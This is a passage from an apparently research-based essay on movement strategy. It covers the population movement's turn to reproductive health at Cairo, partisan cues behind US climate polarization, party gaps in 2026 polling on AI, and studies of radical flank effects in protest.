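Blackford has not returned the club to a single issue. Her letter argued that if only a narrow group cares about the environment, "our wins will be limited". *We the People* (2026), in the club's magazine, is about the club's history of defending both public lands and democracy.

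## When new allies rewrite the goal: from population control to reproductive health

The large environmental organizations responded to their critics with new programs and some new hires but mostly kept their old goals. In the population movement, the critics replaced the goal. From the 1950s, the movement's leaders wanted to slow population growth in poor countries. In 1994, a United Nations conference in Cairo adopted a program that rejected birth control targets and put women's health and rights first. Women's health advocates had worked toward this change for years, some from inside the foundations that funded population control.

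### What the founders wanted and what they counted

In 1952 John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the oil magnate, founded the Population Council after failing to persuade his fellow trustees at the Rockefeller Foundation to spend heavily on contraceptive research, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller III Births the Population Council* reports that he gave it $100,000 and soon another $1.25 million, and that the Ford Foundation added $2 million during the 1950s.

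Demographers supplied the argument for population control. Cheap public health measures had cut death rates across Asia while birth rates stayed high, and demographers feared that growing populations would outrun food supplies, hold back industry and make communism attractive. In *Feminists and neo-Malthusians*, Hodgson and Watkins (1997) trace how people with these views, whom they call neo-Malthusians, made and lost allies over the twentieth century.

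Some of those allies were eugenicists, who wanted people they considered superior to have more children and others to have fewer. Frederick Osborn, who followed Rockefeller as the Council's president in 1957, had helped found the American Eugenics Society. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website about nonprofits, describes him as a leader of "reform eugenics", which tried to shed the older movement's racism and anti-Semitism. Margaret Sanger, who led the American campaign to legalize birth control, had turned to eugenicists in the 1920s after women's suffrage leaders refused to help her. They gave her scientific prestige, and she shared their belief that the "less fit" should have fewer children. So the birth control movement took on the stigma of eugenics partly through an earlier attempt to broaden its support.

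By the early 1960s population organizations had a standard method for winning over a government. They paid for its students to learn demography in the United States, surveyed its citizens to show that many wanted contraception, and opened a few private clinics as a model for a national program. Success meant more people using contraception and a lower birth rate. The Council developed intrauterine devices and later implants, partly because they kept working without further effort by the user. Feminists came to distrust some of these methods because a woman who changes her mind about an implant needs a clinician to remove it.

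Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) spread the alarm about population growth that later divided the Sierra Club over immigration. By 1970, 88% of Americans thought the world had a population problem. Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, later proposed outlawing third children. The main population organizations rejected compulsion, partly on principle and partly because talk of it would frighten the governments they were courting.

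### The revolt at Bucharest

Many Black organizations in the United States were suspicious of white experts who wanted poor women of color to have fewer babies, and the more radical ones called it genocide. In 1973 they learned that a federally funded clinic in Alabama had sterilized two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14, after their mother, who could not read, marked a consent form with an X. Feminists on the left, such as the historian Linda Gordon, argued that population control was eugenics applied to the whole world. Hodgson and Watkins suspect that population leaders ignored these critics because they could choose to listen only to more moderate feminists, who supported access to birth control.

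In 1973, two dozen population experts met at a Rockefeller Foundation villa on Lake Como. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, none was a woman and only two came from the developing world. Some of them expected the UN's World Population Conference in Bucharest the next year to endorse their aims. Instead, delegates from newly independent countries joined feminists in attacking the draft plan, and the conference added more than 300 amendments. The delegates' slogan, "development is the best contraceptive", came from Karan Singh, an Indian politician.

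The final plan kept family planning but justified it by the right of couples and individuals to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have. Few population leaders objected, because the wording made their programs look less colonial. A secret US government study that year recommended stressing individual rights to "minimize charges of an imperialist motivation". But it is hard to accept that right and still justify pressing people to have smaller families.

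### India's Emergency

In June 1975 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no office, made sterilization his personal cause. Singh, by then health minister, abandoned his own slogan and announced a policy in 1976 that let states make sterilization compulsory.

A commission of inquiry later collected the figures, which India's Ministry of Home Affairs repeated to Parliament in *Data on Sterilization* (2025). Doctors performed 2.6 million sterilizations in the year to March 1976 and 8.1 million the year after, when the target was 4.3 million. Delhi carried out nearly five times its target and Madhya Pradesh almost four times. The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people. When a member of Parliament asked whether the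 records separate voluntary from forced operations, the ministry gave no breakdown.

Most of the patients were men. *Male sterilization and violence* puts the number of vasectomies at 6.2 million, about four times the number of male sterilizations the year before. Officials with quotas to fill withheld wages, permits and housing from people who would not comply. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* reports that the campaign fell hardest on the poor and lower castes. In September 1976 alone, doctors sterilized 1.7 million people, which The Luminary, a Lancaster University magazine, equates to the total for an average year in the previous decade.

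Gandhi lost the March 1977 election, and anger about sterilization was one of the main reasons. The next year, the number of operations fell below one million.

American population organizations did not run this campaign, but they had spent two decades telling governments that population growth was an emergency, and the public associated them with what India did. In the 1980s they faced the same problem over China, where officials enforcing the one-child policy pressed women into late abortions. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), traces the abuses to a more basic fault, that the movement's leaders believed they knew poor people's interests better than the poor did and never had to answer to them.

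### Changing the movement from inside

Rockefeller had surprised his colleagues at Bucharest by calling for "new and urgent attention to the role of women". Bernard Berelson, the Population Council's president, had drafted a speech for him about lowering birth rates. Joan Dunlop, an aide Rockefeller had hired in 1973 to take a fresh look at the field, thought the draft ignored politics and power. She and Adrienne Germain, another women's health advocate, wrote the version he delivered.

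Berelson resigned soon after. He cited ill health, though the archive's historians think the quarrel contributed, and he told Rockefeller that the field had changed "in my view for the worse". In 1976 Rockefeller and Dunlop replaced him with George Zeidenstein, a self-described feminist from the Ford Foundation's office in Bangladesh. Berelson and the head of Ford's population program had advised against the choice. The population movement depended on a few rich men and foundations, so an adviser who persuaded one of them could help choose the next president of its leading organization. A movement with thousands of donors would have been much harder to redirect this way.

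Dunlop and Germain then built their own base. In 1980 the Population Crisis Committee, a lobbying group, gave a grant to a small organization that became the International Women's Health Coalition. Dunlop became its president in 1984 and Germain its vice president. They soon replaced the committee's money with grants from larger foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, where officers sympathetic to feminism were taking over from the old population staff.

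Meanwhile the movement was losing its other supporters. New crop varieties had eased fears of famine, economists doubted that population growth did much to keep countries poor, and the end of the Cold War removed the fear of communism. In 1984 the Reagan administration called population growth "a neutral phenomenon" and stopped funding foreign family planning groups that provided abortions.

### The bargain at Cairo

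By the early 1990s each side had something the other needed. Population organizations had budgets, clinics and contacts in health ministries, but their rationale no longer persuaded many people. Women's health advocates had moral authority and a large international network. They wanted services for reproductive infections and for unmarried women and teenagers, which would have taken decades to build from nothing.

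Steven Sinding of the Rockefeller Foundation found a way to reconcile the two. His analysis of survey data suggested that every country would reach its target for birth rates if women had the number of children they wanted. Programs could therefore drop the targets and help women get the contraception they were asking for. People who worried about population growth could expect the same result, and feminists could support the program without accepting that growth was a problem.

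The women still had to agree among themselves. The coalition circulated a statement that more than 2,200 people signed. In January 1994 it used Ford money to bring over 200 activists to Rio de Janeiro, many of whom thought all population policy was coercive. After five days they agreed to speak with a united voice in Cairo.

The Cairo program never uses the phrase "population problem". It rules out coercion, incentives and quotas for family planning providers, and it makes reproductive health the purpose of population programs. It still states in a few passages that slower population growth gives countries more time to fight poverty. Most of the conference's disputes were with the Vatican over abortion, and hardly anyone defended the old goal of population control.

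Some critics thought the population organizations had changed only their vocabulary. *Woman's Freedom* (1988), a review in the magazine Fifth Estate, explains that Betsy Hartmann had argued in a 1987 book that overpopulation was not the underlying cause of hunger. She accused the population establishment of borrowing "the language of women's rights" to avoid harder questions about race and class. She noted that its leaders would call for educating women but not for land reform or canceling debts. The secret study of 1974 shows that her suspicion was reasonable. But the Cairo conference also banned quotas and incentives, which an organization that wanted only better publicity would not have needed to give up.

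Practice changed more slowly. India abolished its national sterilization targets in 1996, yet in 2014 more than a dozen women died after operations at sterilization camps in the state of Chhattisgarh.

Hodgson and Watkins expected the alliance to break. The lasting alliances they had studied rested on shared beliefs, a common goal and benefits for both sides, and this one seemed weak on all three. Germain told them that probably most of her constituency did not think population was a problem. Hodgson and Watkins also pointed out that birth rates had fallen in many places where women had not gained equality, so one of the program's central claims was doubtful. Even so, the main population organizations have kept to the Cairo language for three decades. One reason may be that too few people still defended the old goal for anyone to gain by returning to it.

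### Rescue or mission drift?

The demographer Charles Westoff called Cairo a triumph for advocates of women's reproductive health "but a disappointment to many concerned about population growth". Others predicted that by broadening its agenda, the field would lose the funding it had raised for a narrower one.

The funding figures appear to support them. Donors gave $723 million for family planning in 1995 and $338 million in 2007, and family planning's share of all population aid fell from 55% to 5%, the head of the UN's population fund (UNFPA) told the news agency IPS. Total population aid more than quadrupled in the same period, according to UNFPA's *Financing the ICPD Programme of Action*. Most of the new money went to AIDS. In 2005, 72% of the total went to sexually transmitted diseases, including AIDS, and 7% to family planning, IPS reported. The negotiators at Cairo had expected family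 planning to need about 60% of the budget in 2000.

The yearly figures in a UNFPA brochure (2009) make Cairo look less responsible for the fall in family planning money. That money went up and down after 1995 but was still $725 million in 2002. It dropped to $405 million the next year, as the large AIDS programs were starting, and did not recover in that period. Donors would have paid for AIDS treatment whatever was in the Cairo program. But the program's broad definition of population aid made the loss easier to miss, because the total kept rising while family planning lost more than half its money.

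Congress, however, cut American family planning aid sharply in 1996, when abortion opponents in the House wanted to restore Reagan's restrictions. Population Connection's *What has happened to funding for international family planning?* reports that by 2023 this aid was 45% below its 1995 level after inflation, and 63% lower per woman of reproductive age in the developing world. Starting from 1995, the year before the cut, makes the decline look as large as possible. Hodgson and Watkins thought the alliance with feminists had exposed family planning to the fight over abortion. But abortion opponents would probably have attacked the programs anyway. Reagan imposed his restrictions ten years before Cairo, and every Republican president since 1985 has withheld money from UNFPA, according to Population Connection Action Fund's *International Family Planning Funding*.

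Defenders of the new approach reply that voluntary services worked better. Zimbabwe Now's *Funding Cuts Threaten Global Family-Planning Gains* cites FP2030, an international partnership, which counted 101 million more women using modern contraception in low- and lower-middle-income countries in 2025 than in 2012. Some of that increase came from population growth, and contraceptive use had been rising since the 1960s, so the trend cannot show how much Cairo contributed.

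India is a more direct comparison because its government tried force and the program collapsed within a year. By about 2020, after decades of mostly voluntary programs, more schooling and rising incomes, the average Indian woman was having two children. China's birth rate also fell under heavy state pressure, much of it before the one-child policy began, so coercion can sometimes lower birth rates. The stronger argument for Cairo is that governments had no right to coerce people this way.

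Whether the field drifted from its mission depends on whose mission one means. Dunlop, in *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council* (2000), wrote that Rockefeller had always seen population control as a means of fighting poverty. She was hardly neutral, having written his most famous speech, but if she was right, he changed only his method. Berelson's purpose was slower population growth itself, and his successors gave it up. Either way, the founders' side lost the goal openly, in a negotiated text that its own organizations supported. The later shift of money from contraception to AIDS fits the usual meaning of mission drift better, because no one at Cairo had chosen it.

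### New names for old organizations

Population organizations also tried to distance themselves from their past by changing their names. The first important change distanced the movement from feminists rather than eugenicists. In 1942 the American birth control movement adopted the name Planned Parenthood, which suggested families and children more than women and sex. The Population Crisis Committee later became Population Action International, and in 2002 Zero Population Growth became Population Connection. The Sterilization League of New Jersey, founded in 1937, is now called EngenderHealth after several name changes.

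Two organizations later dropped the names of birth control pioneers. In July 2020 Planned Parenthood's New York affiliate removed Sanger's name from its Manhattan clinic because of her ties to eugenics. That November the British charity Marie Stopes International, named after a woman who had also supported eugenics, became MSI Reproductive Choices.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this improved an organization's standing. The Population Council is a useful comparison because it kept its name. Critics still bring up Osborn, but the Council went on working in scores of countries and spent $87 million in 2014. Changing its leadership and programs seems to have been enough to keep its donors.

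### After the American withdrawal

The United States supplied 43% of donor governments' family planning money in 2024, according to a chart published by the Population Institute (2026). In 2025 the Trump administration closed the agency that ran most of this work and ended the programs. The administration excluded family planning from its waivers for lifesaving aid and withdrew from UNFPA in January 2026, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a regularly updated guide. Congress still set aside $575 million for family planning in 2026.

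KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025* (2026) reports that total donor government funding for family planning fell to $775 million that year, the lowest since records began in 2012. The UN secretary-general has proposed merging UNFPA with UN Women, according to Devex's *How the family planning community is fighting back*.

The old argument for population control would probably not have prevented the funding cuts. Many governments now worry about too few births, and even in India, the world's most populous country, the head of the Population Foundation of India told The Week in 2025 that "our people are our greatest asset". The Population Institute, which once campaigned mainly for population control, now warns that women will have less access to services and fewer methods to choose from. Its leaders are using the same argument their critics brought to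 Cairo. That argument persuaded the foundations and the UN, but the women with the most to lose from the cuts live in poor countries and cannot vote in American elections.

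## How party leaders turn a shared concern into a partisan one

The population movement changed its argument at Cairo, but its American funding still depended on which party held the White House. Climate activists faced a bigger problem, because their issue came to divide voters as well as presidents. At the end of the 1980s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to want more government spending on the environment. By 2021, they were more than 50 percentage points apart on global warming.

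Many researchers attribute much of that change to party cues, signals from a party's leaders to its voters about which side of an issue the party is on. Movements need politicians to pass laws, but politicians who take up a cause also mark it as their party's.

### How a party cue works

A cue starts when a politician takes a public position, which news outlets report along with the politician's name and party. Voters who notice the report may adopt or reject the view depending on whether they trust the politician. A leader can therefore drive the other party's voters away from a cause by supporting it.

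In February 2015 James Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) recounts how a colleague replied that every major American scientific society considered climate change real. Senators could believe the societies, he said, or "the Senator with the snowball". Someone who saw this on the evening news would have learned which party doubted global warming, but almost nothing about the climate itself.

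Relying on party cues can be reasonable. Hardly anyone can check a climate model, and a voter who has agreed with a party about taxes for twenty years has some reason to expect to agree with it about climate policy. The shortcut works badly when leaders have motives their voters don't share, such as keeping a donor happy.

Cues can also fail. Reagan spoke against the nuclear freeze for two years, and support for it in the polls barely moved.

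### Climate opinion since 1990

The longest record of American opinion on the environment is the General Social Survey, which has asked people whether the government spends too little on it. AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies the future of AI, summarizes the answers from 1974 to 2012 in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little". The gap closed during the 1980s as support for more spending rose in both parties, but faster among Republicans. In the 1990s and 2000s, Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support stayed roughly constant.

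Gallup began asking about global warming later, and found a party gap of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021. In early 2023 the Pew Research Center asked which of 21 policies should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The parties differed by 46 points on climate change and 47 on protecting the environment, about ten points more than on any other policy.

*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analyzes ten national Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, the middle of this period. In 2001, liberals were about 18 points more likely than conservatives to believe that global warming had already begun. By 2010 the difference was 44 points, with both groups having shifted but conservatives more so.

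They also found that among liberals and Democrats, people with more schooling were more likely to accept the scientific consensus and to worry about warming. Among conservatives and Republicans, the effect of education was weaker or ran the other way. If ignorance caused the disagreement, the gap between the parties should have been smaller among educated people. But educated people follow politics more closely, so they hear more cues from party leaders. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) reached a similar conclusion from Gallup polls in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Voters seemed to sort themselves by party only as they acquired information and learned what their leaders thought.

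These studies share a weakness. Gallup interviewed different people each time, so the polls cannot distinguish Republicans who changed their minds about the climate from people who changed parties. Some moderates who worried about warming probably stopped calling themselves Republicans for other reasons, which would widen the gap between the parties even without cues from their leaders.

### Testing whether voters follow leaders

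In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula measured how often politicians from each party appeared in climate coverage by major American news outlets over several decades, and compared the results with polls from the same years. Democrats appeared more often than Republicans and said clearly that warming was real and serious, while Republican messages were mixed for a long time. Yet Republican voters became more skeptical, and their skepticism tended to grow after Democrats had been prominent in the news. Merkley and Stecula concluded that many Republican voters were reacting against Democrats more than following their own leaders.

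If that is right, Al Gore's fame helped make global warming a partisan issue. Gore, the Democratic vice president from 1993 to 2001, did more than any other politician to make people aware of the problem, but every appearance also reminded Republicans that it was associated with Democrats. A study of timing cannot rule out other causes, though. Democrats tended to be in the news when climate bills were before Congress, and opponents of those bills were also spending heavily then.

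An experiment avoids that difficulty, because the researcher decides who hears which cue. Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman ran one for *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018). They first surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and found that most Republicans, like most Democrats, accepted that climate change was happening and that people were partly responsible. They then described a climate policy, such as a carbon tax, and varied which party's politicians supported it. Both Democrats and Republicans liked a policy better when they thought their own party had proposed it. Both groups also overestimated how strongly other members of their party would follow the sponsor. A politician who believes that estimate may be afraid to cross party lines even when voters would accept it.

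The experiment shows that a sponsor's party can change support for a policy among people who share a basic belief about the problem. But it measured reactions to one short description, whereas voters usually hear many conflicting messages over years.

In *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested a remedy outside the laboratory. For a month they ran online video advertisements in two competitive congressional districts, with speakers conservatives might trust, including Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian. In surveys of 1,600 people, the campaign raised Republicans' belief that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful by several percentage points.

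That is a good result for a month of advertising, since most political advertisements have very little effect. But it is small compared with a gap of 50 points, and the surveys measured beliefs rather than votes. Conservative messengers can persuade some conservatives, but a movement has to find people willing to take the political risk, and Inglis's career suggests this is hard. He proposed a carbon tax in Congress in 2009 and lost his primary the following year, which he attributes partly to his position on climate change.

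### Did environmentalists choose the wrong allies?

In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his report for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that the environmental movement helped make its cause partisan. He writes that from the 1980s until the early 1990s, environmentalists and climate scientists sought Democratic allies but neglected Republicans, who were still receptive. Several flawed attempts at legislation followed in the 1990s, and fossil fuel companies then had an opening to ally with Republicans. He thinks the resulting partisanship won environmentalism no extra public support and made it less effective.

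Heninger thinks the split was avoidable mainly because it is so unusual. A 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies asked people whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. Left and right did not differ significantly in seven of them, including France and South Korea, where politics in general is about as partisan as in the United States. The American gap was almost twice as large as the next largest. Heninger also points out that the Republican Party already favored small government and social conservatism under Reagan, when its voters were becoming more supportive of environmental spending.

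Republican leaders seem to have been open to climate policy at first. During his 1988 campaign, George H. W. Bush promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president, he signed a stronger Clean Air Act in 1990 and the United Nations climate treaty in 1992. In 1993, President Clinton and Vice President Gore proposed a broad tax on energy, which passed the House with almost entirely Democratic votes but failed in the Senate.

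One critic wrote a mock peer review of Heninger's report and recommended rejecting it. The critic accepted that the polarization was real and found it somewhat convincing that Gore and Clinton had contributed to it, but objected to the report's method. It rules out the other explanations it considers and blames what remains, and historical events rarely have so few possible causes. The critic also found little in the report about what environmental organizations did in those years, and very little evidence that congressional Republicans would have welcomed them. Finally, the report doesn't explain what activists should have done instead, given that they had little power to produce a Republican counterpart to Gore.

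The critic also raised the possibility that neither party would have supported serious action without the alliance. Gore lost the 2000 election by a few hundred votes in Florida, so backing Democrats may have been a reasonable bet even though it failed.

Most of this criticism seems right. Foreign examples show that a country can avoid a partisan split over climate, but not that American activists could have avoided one by visiting Republican offices more often. Heninger's account fits best with what Merkley and Stecula found about the news. A cause whose best-known advocates all belong to one party will repel some of the other party's voters, whether the movement chose those advocates or accepted the only ones who volunteered.

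### Organized industry opposition

The rival explanation traces the partisan split to the fossil fuel industry. Limits on carbon threatened the income of coal, oil and gas companies, and the first American policies that would have seriously reduced it appeared in the 1990s, when Republican support for environmental spending began to fall. *Social Bases of Climate Change* (2009) cites earlier research showing that most of the contrarians who publicly disputed climate science benefited substantially from ties to fossil fuel associations and conservative think tanks. Those think tanks gave Republican politicians arguments, experts and a reason to believe that opposing climate policy was a matter of principle.

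The industry explanation also helps account for Heninger's foreign comparison. The seven places without a significant gap were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and all except Britain produce little oil, gas or coal. Companies have less reason to fund doubt about climate science where they have no wells or mines to protect.

Industry had allies in both parties, however. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, and one of the measure's two main sponsors was Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. Companies presumably wanted to keep both parties on their side. Money and lobbying explain why powerful people resisted climate policy, but they don't fully explain why that resistance became concentrated in one party.

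The partisan split over warming may come partly from outside the climate debate. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, agreed with McCright and Dunlap that the split was entwined with a broader polarization. They opened with Senator Rand Paul's view that American cooperation on climate was "anti-American and anti-freedom", an objection that has little to do with carbon. A party committed to limited government had reason to dislike a problem whose proposed remedies were taxes, regulations and treaties. But general polarization cannot be the whole cause, because climate divides the parties more than almost any other issue does.

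Organized opposition is the best-supported explanation for why Republican leaders moved away from climate policy. Party cues explain how their position, and the Democrats' opposite one, reached voters who had never read anything from a think tank. Heninger may be right that closer ties to Republicans would have slowed this process, but he has not shown that they would have stopped it.

### AI opinion by party in the autumn of 2026

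President Trump has given Republican voters a clear cue on AI. He opposes slowing its development because China might gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). His officials sent a similar message in September when they attacked effective altruism. In polls taken around that time, Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but the size of the gap varied widely with the question.

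The table uses four of these polls. The figures on serious risks come from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a YouGov survey for *The Economist*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults. The October Reuters/Ipsos figures come from *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by 商傳媒. The last two rows come from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

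| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Government should limit data center construction (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (likely voters, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
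| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (likely voters, September) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The biggest gap is on the question that names Trump, and the smallest is on a general preference for safety over innovation. Most Republicans think AI is moving too fast and want stricter rules, which puts them closer to Democrats than to Trump on AI. In the poll of likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. Many had apparently not heard his position or had not decided how to respond to it. Republicans also hear conflicting cues, since Trump's ally Steve Bannon, like Senator Bernie Sanders, has called for federal action on AI.

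Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job.

### Worry about AI and willingness to slow it down

People can think a technology is dangerous and still want their country to build it first. In *Politico*'s September poll, most respondents thought AI might destroy humanity, but they split over whether reducing that risk would justify slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

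Other polls found much more support for slowing down when their questions included a smaller drawback or none. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55% thought slowing AI would be good and 13% bad, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

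Mentioning foreign competition does not always reduce support. The Reuters/Ipsos respondents preferred safe development to keeping the country ahead by 73% to 23%. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose a careful approach over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In both polls, people could choose caution without conceding that the United States would lose anything by it, whereas *Politico* asked them to accept that it might.

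This makes China the issue on which a party line is most likely to form. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. They disagreed more about competing with other countries and about limiting harm to the environment. Trump may not have caused the difference over competition, because his voters may have cared more about it before he said anything. But he can appeal to that concern without having to convince anyone that AI is safe.

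### Is the gap growing?

In August 2023, nearly equal shares of Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). An October 2025 analysis by Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and behavior, still found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

The best evidence of a change comes from a question that YouGov has repeated since 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives are not the same groups as Democrats and Republicans, but they overlap heavily.

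A similar shift appears in answers to a milder question about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center found that from 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the two were about level, at 50% and 51%. The Republican figure had dropped 9 points since 2023, while the Democratic one had risen steadily. The national total doesn't reflect this shift, because it stayed between 50% and 52% in every year from 2023 to 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

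On the more frightening question, the gap opened because liberals became more worried, not because conservatives became less worried. Liberals may have been reacting against Trump and the technology executives who supported him, much as Republicans seem to have reacted against Gore. They may also have paid more attention to news about AI's effects on jobs. Two surveys three years apart are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

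In early May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast. By the end of that month, the figures were 71% and 66% (YouGov, 2026). In September, when the White House began its campaign against effective altruism, AP-NORC found a much larger gap of 22 points. This is weak evidence of a sharp break that month, because AP-NORC used a different panel and slightly different wording from YouGov.

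The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better evidence of opinion before September, because the center interviewed mostly the same people twice. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 80% and 58% did. The gap therefore exceeded 20 points months before the attacks and was not widening. Nobody has yet published answers to the same questions from after September, so the effect of the president's cue remains unknown.

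The partisan gap on AI is also modest by American standards. In November 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress asked likely voters what worried them more about regulating AI, and then about regulating business in general. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows the parties 9 points apart on the leading answer about AI and at least 34 points apart on business. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, found that the parties differed less over AI's effect on the environment than over any other industry's in its poll.

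Trump promotes building data centers, yet the share of Republicans who oppose one in their own area rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's two surveys. Democratic opposition also rose, from 57% to 69%. People can judge a data center in their own town without guidance from party leaders. A warning about AI systems that do not exist yet will be harder for them to judge, so they are more likely to rely on a party they trust.

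## Distancing from founders and radicals: when it helps and when it backfires

Activists can decide what to say about the people who embarrass them. For AI safety, those people include a few who have talked about violence or allegedly used it, and the effective altruists who funded much of the field. Disowning them might win back some respect, but it might also draw attention to the connection or lose the movement money and staff it cannot easily replace.

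### Contrast and association

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more extreme members change how much support its moderates get. The effect is positive when the moderates gain support, usually by contrast. A group that holds rallies looks reasonable beside one that smashes windows. The effect is negative when the moderates lose support because people who hear about the smashed windows blame the whole movement.

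The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a study of civil rights funding from 1957 to 1970, which examined donations to seven major organizations (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate organizations such as the NAACP, according to Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest. This contradicted a common belief that Black radicalism had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement. Social Change Lab's summary counts Martin Luther King's organization as radical, which few people would do today.

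Donations are a good measure of support because giving costs money, but they don't show why people gave. Jenkins and Eckert thought similar foundation grants channeled the movement away from mass protest. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since radicals may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate group already gets most of the attention.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

An experiment can settle the direction of cause and effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two. In the larger one, 1,656 Americans first read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that its activists had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers also varied the group's goal, which was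 either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

Support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwing and 69 among those who had read about the marches. Willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions was higher by a similar amount. The extreme demand did not increase support for the moderate group, although it made people much less supportive of the group that made it. The other experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants and broadly similar results. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more about a group from what it does than from its carefully worded aims.

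A four-point gain is small, and the study's setup made it easier to see the two groups as different. Participants read about them within minutes of each other, and no opponent told participants that the two were really the same group.

Social Change Lab looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organization, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more. Markus Ostarek, James Ozden and colleagues later published the results in a journal, and Ozden described the dynamic to Grist as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

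A United Nations climate conference during the same two weeks could explain why Friends of the Earth gained support overall, but it explains less well why the gain was linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil in particular. Still, the researchers didn't control who heard about the protest, and their first survey had presented the two organizations together.

These protesters were unarmed. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied 106 mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, some of which took place alongside armed groups fighting for the same cause. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as finding that these armed groups had no significant effect on whether the nonviolent campaign succeeded. But Chenoweth and Schock found that campaigns with an armed flank tended to attract fewer participants, which hurt their chances indirectly. Most of these campaigns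 were trying to bring down a government or drive out an occupier, so they are a distant comparison for a movement that wants new regulations.

Three further experiments tested climate protests in Europe: *They're going too far* in Austria, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation* in France, and *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) in Germany. The table lists them with the American experiment and the British survey.

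| Country and sample | What the radicals did | Effect on moderate groups |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1,656 | Damaged property and threw stones at cars | Gained support |
| Britain, 1,415 | Blocked a motorway | Gained support |
| Austria, 1,407 | Used radical tactics, such as vandalism | Gained support only after rejecting the radicals' actions |
| France, 8,001 | Occupied an office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure | No gain found |
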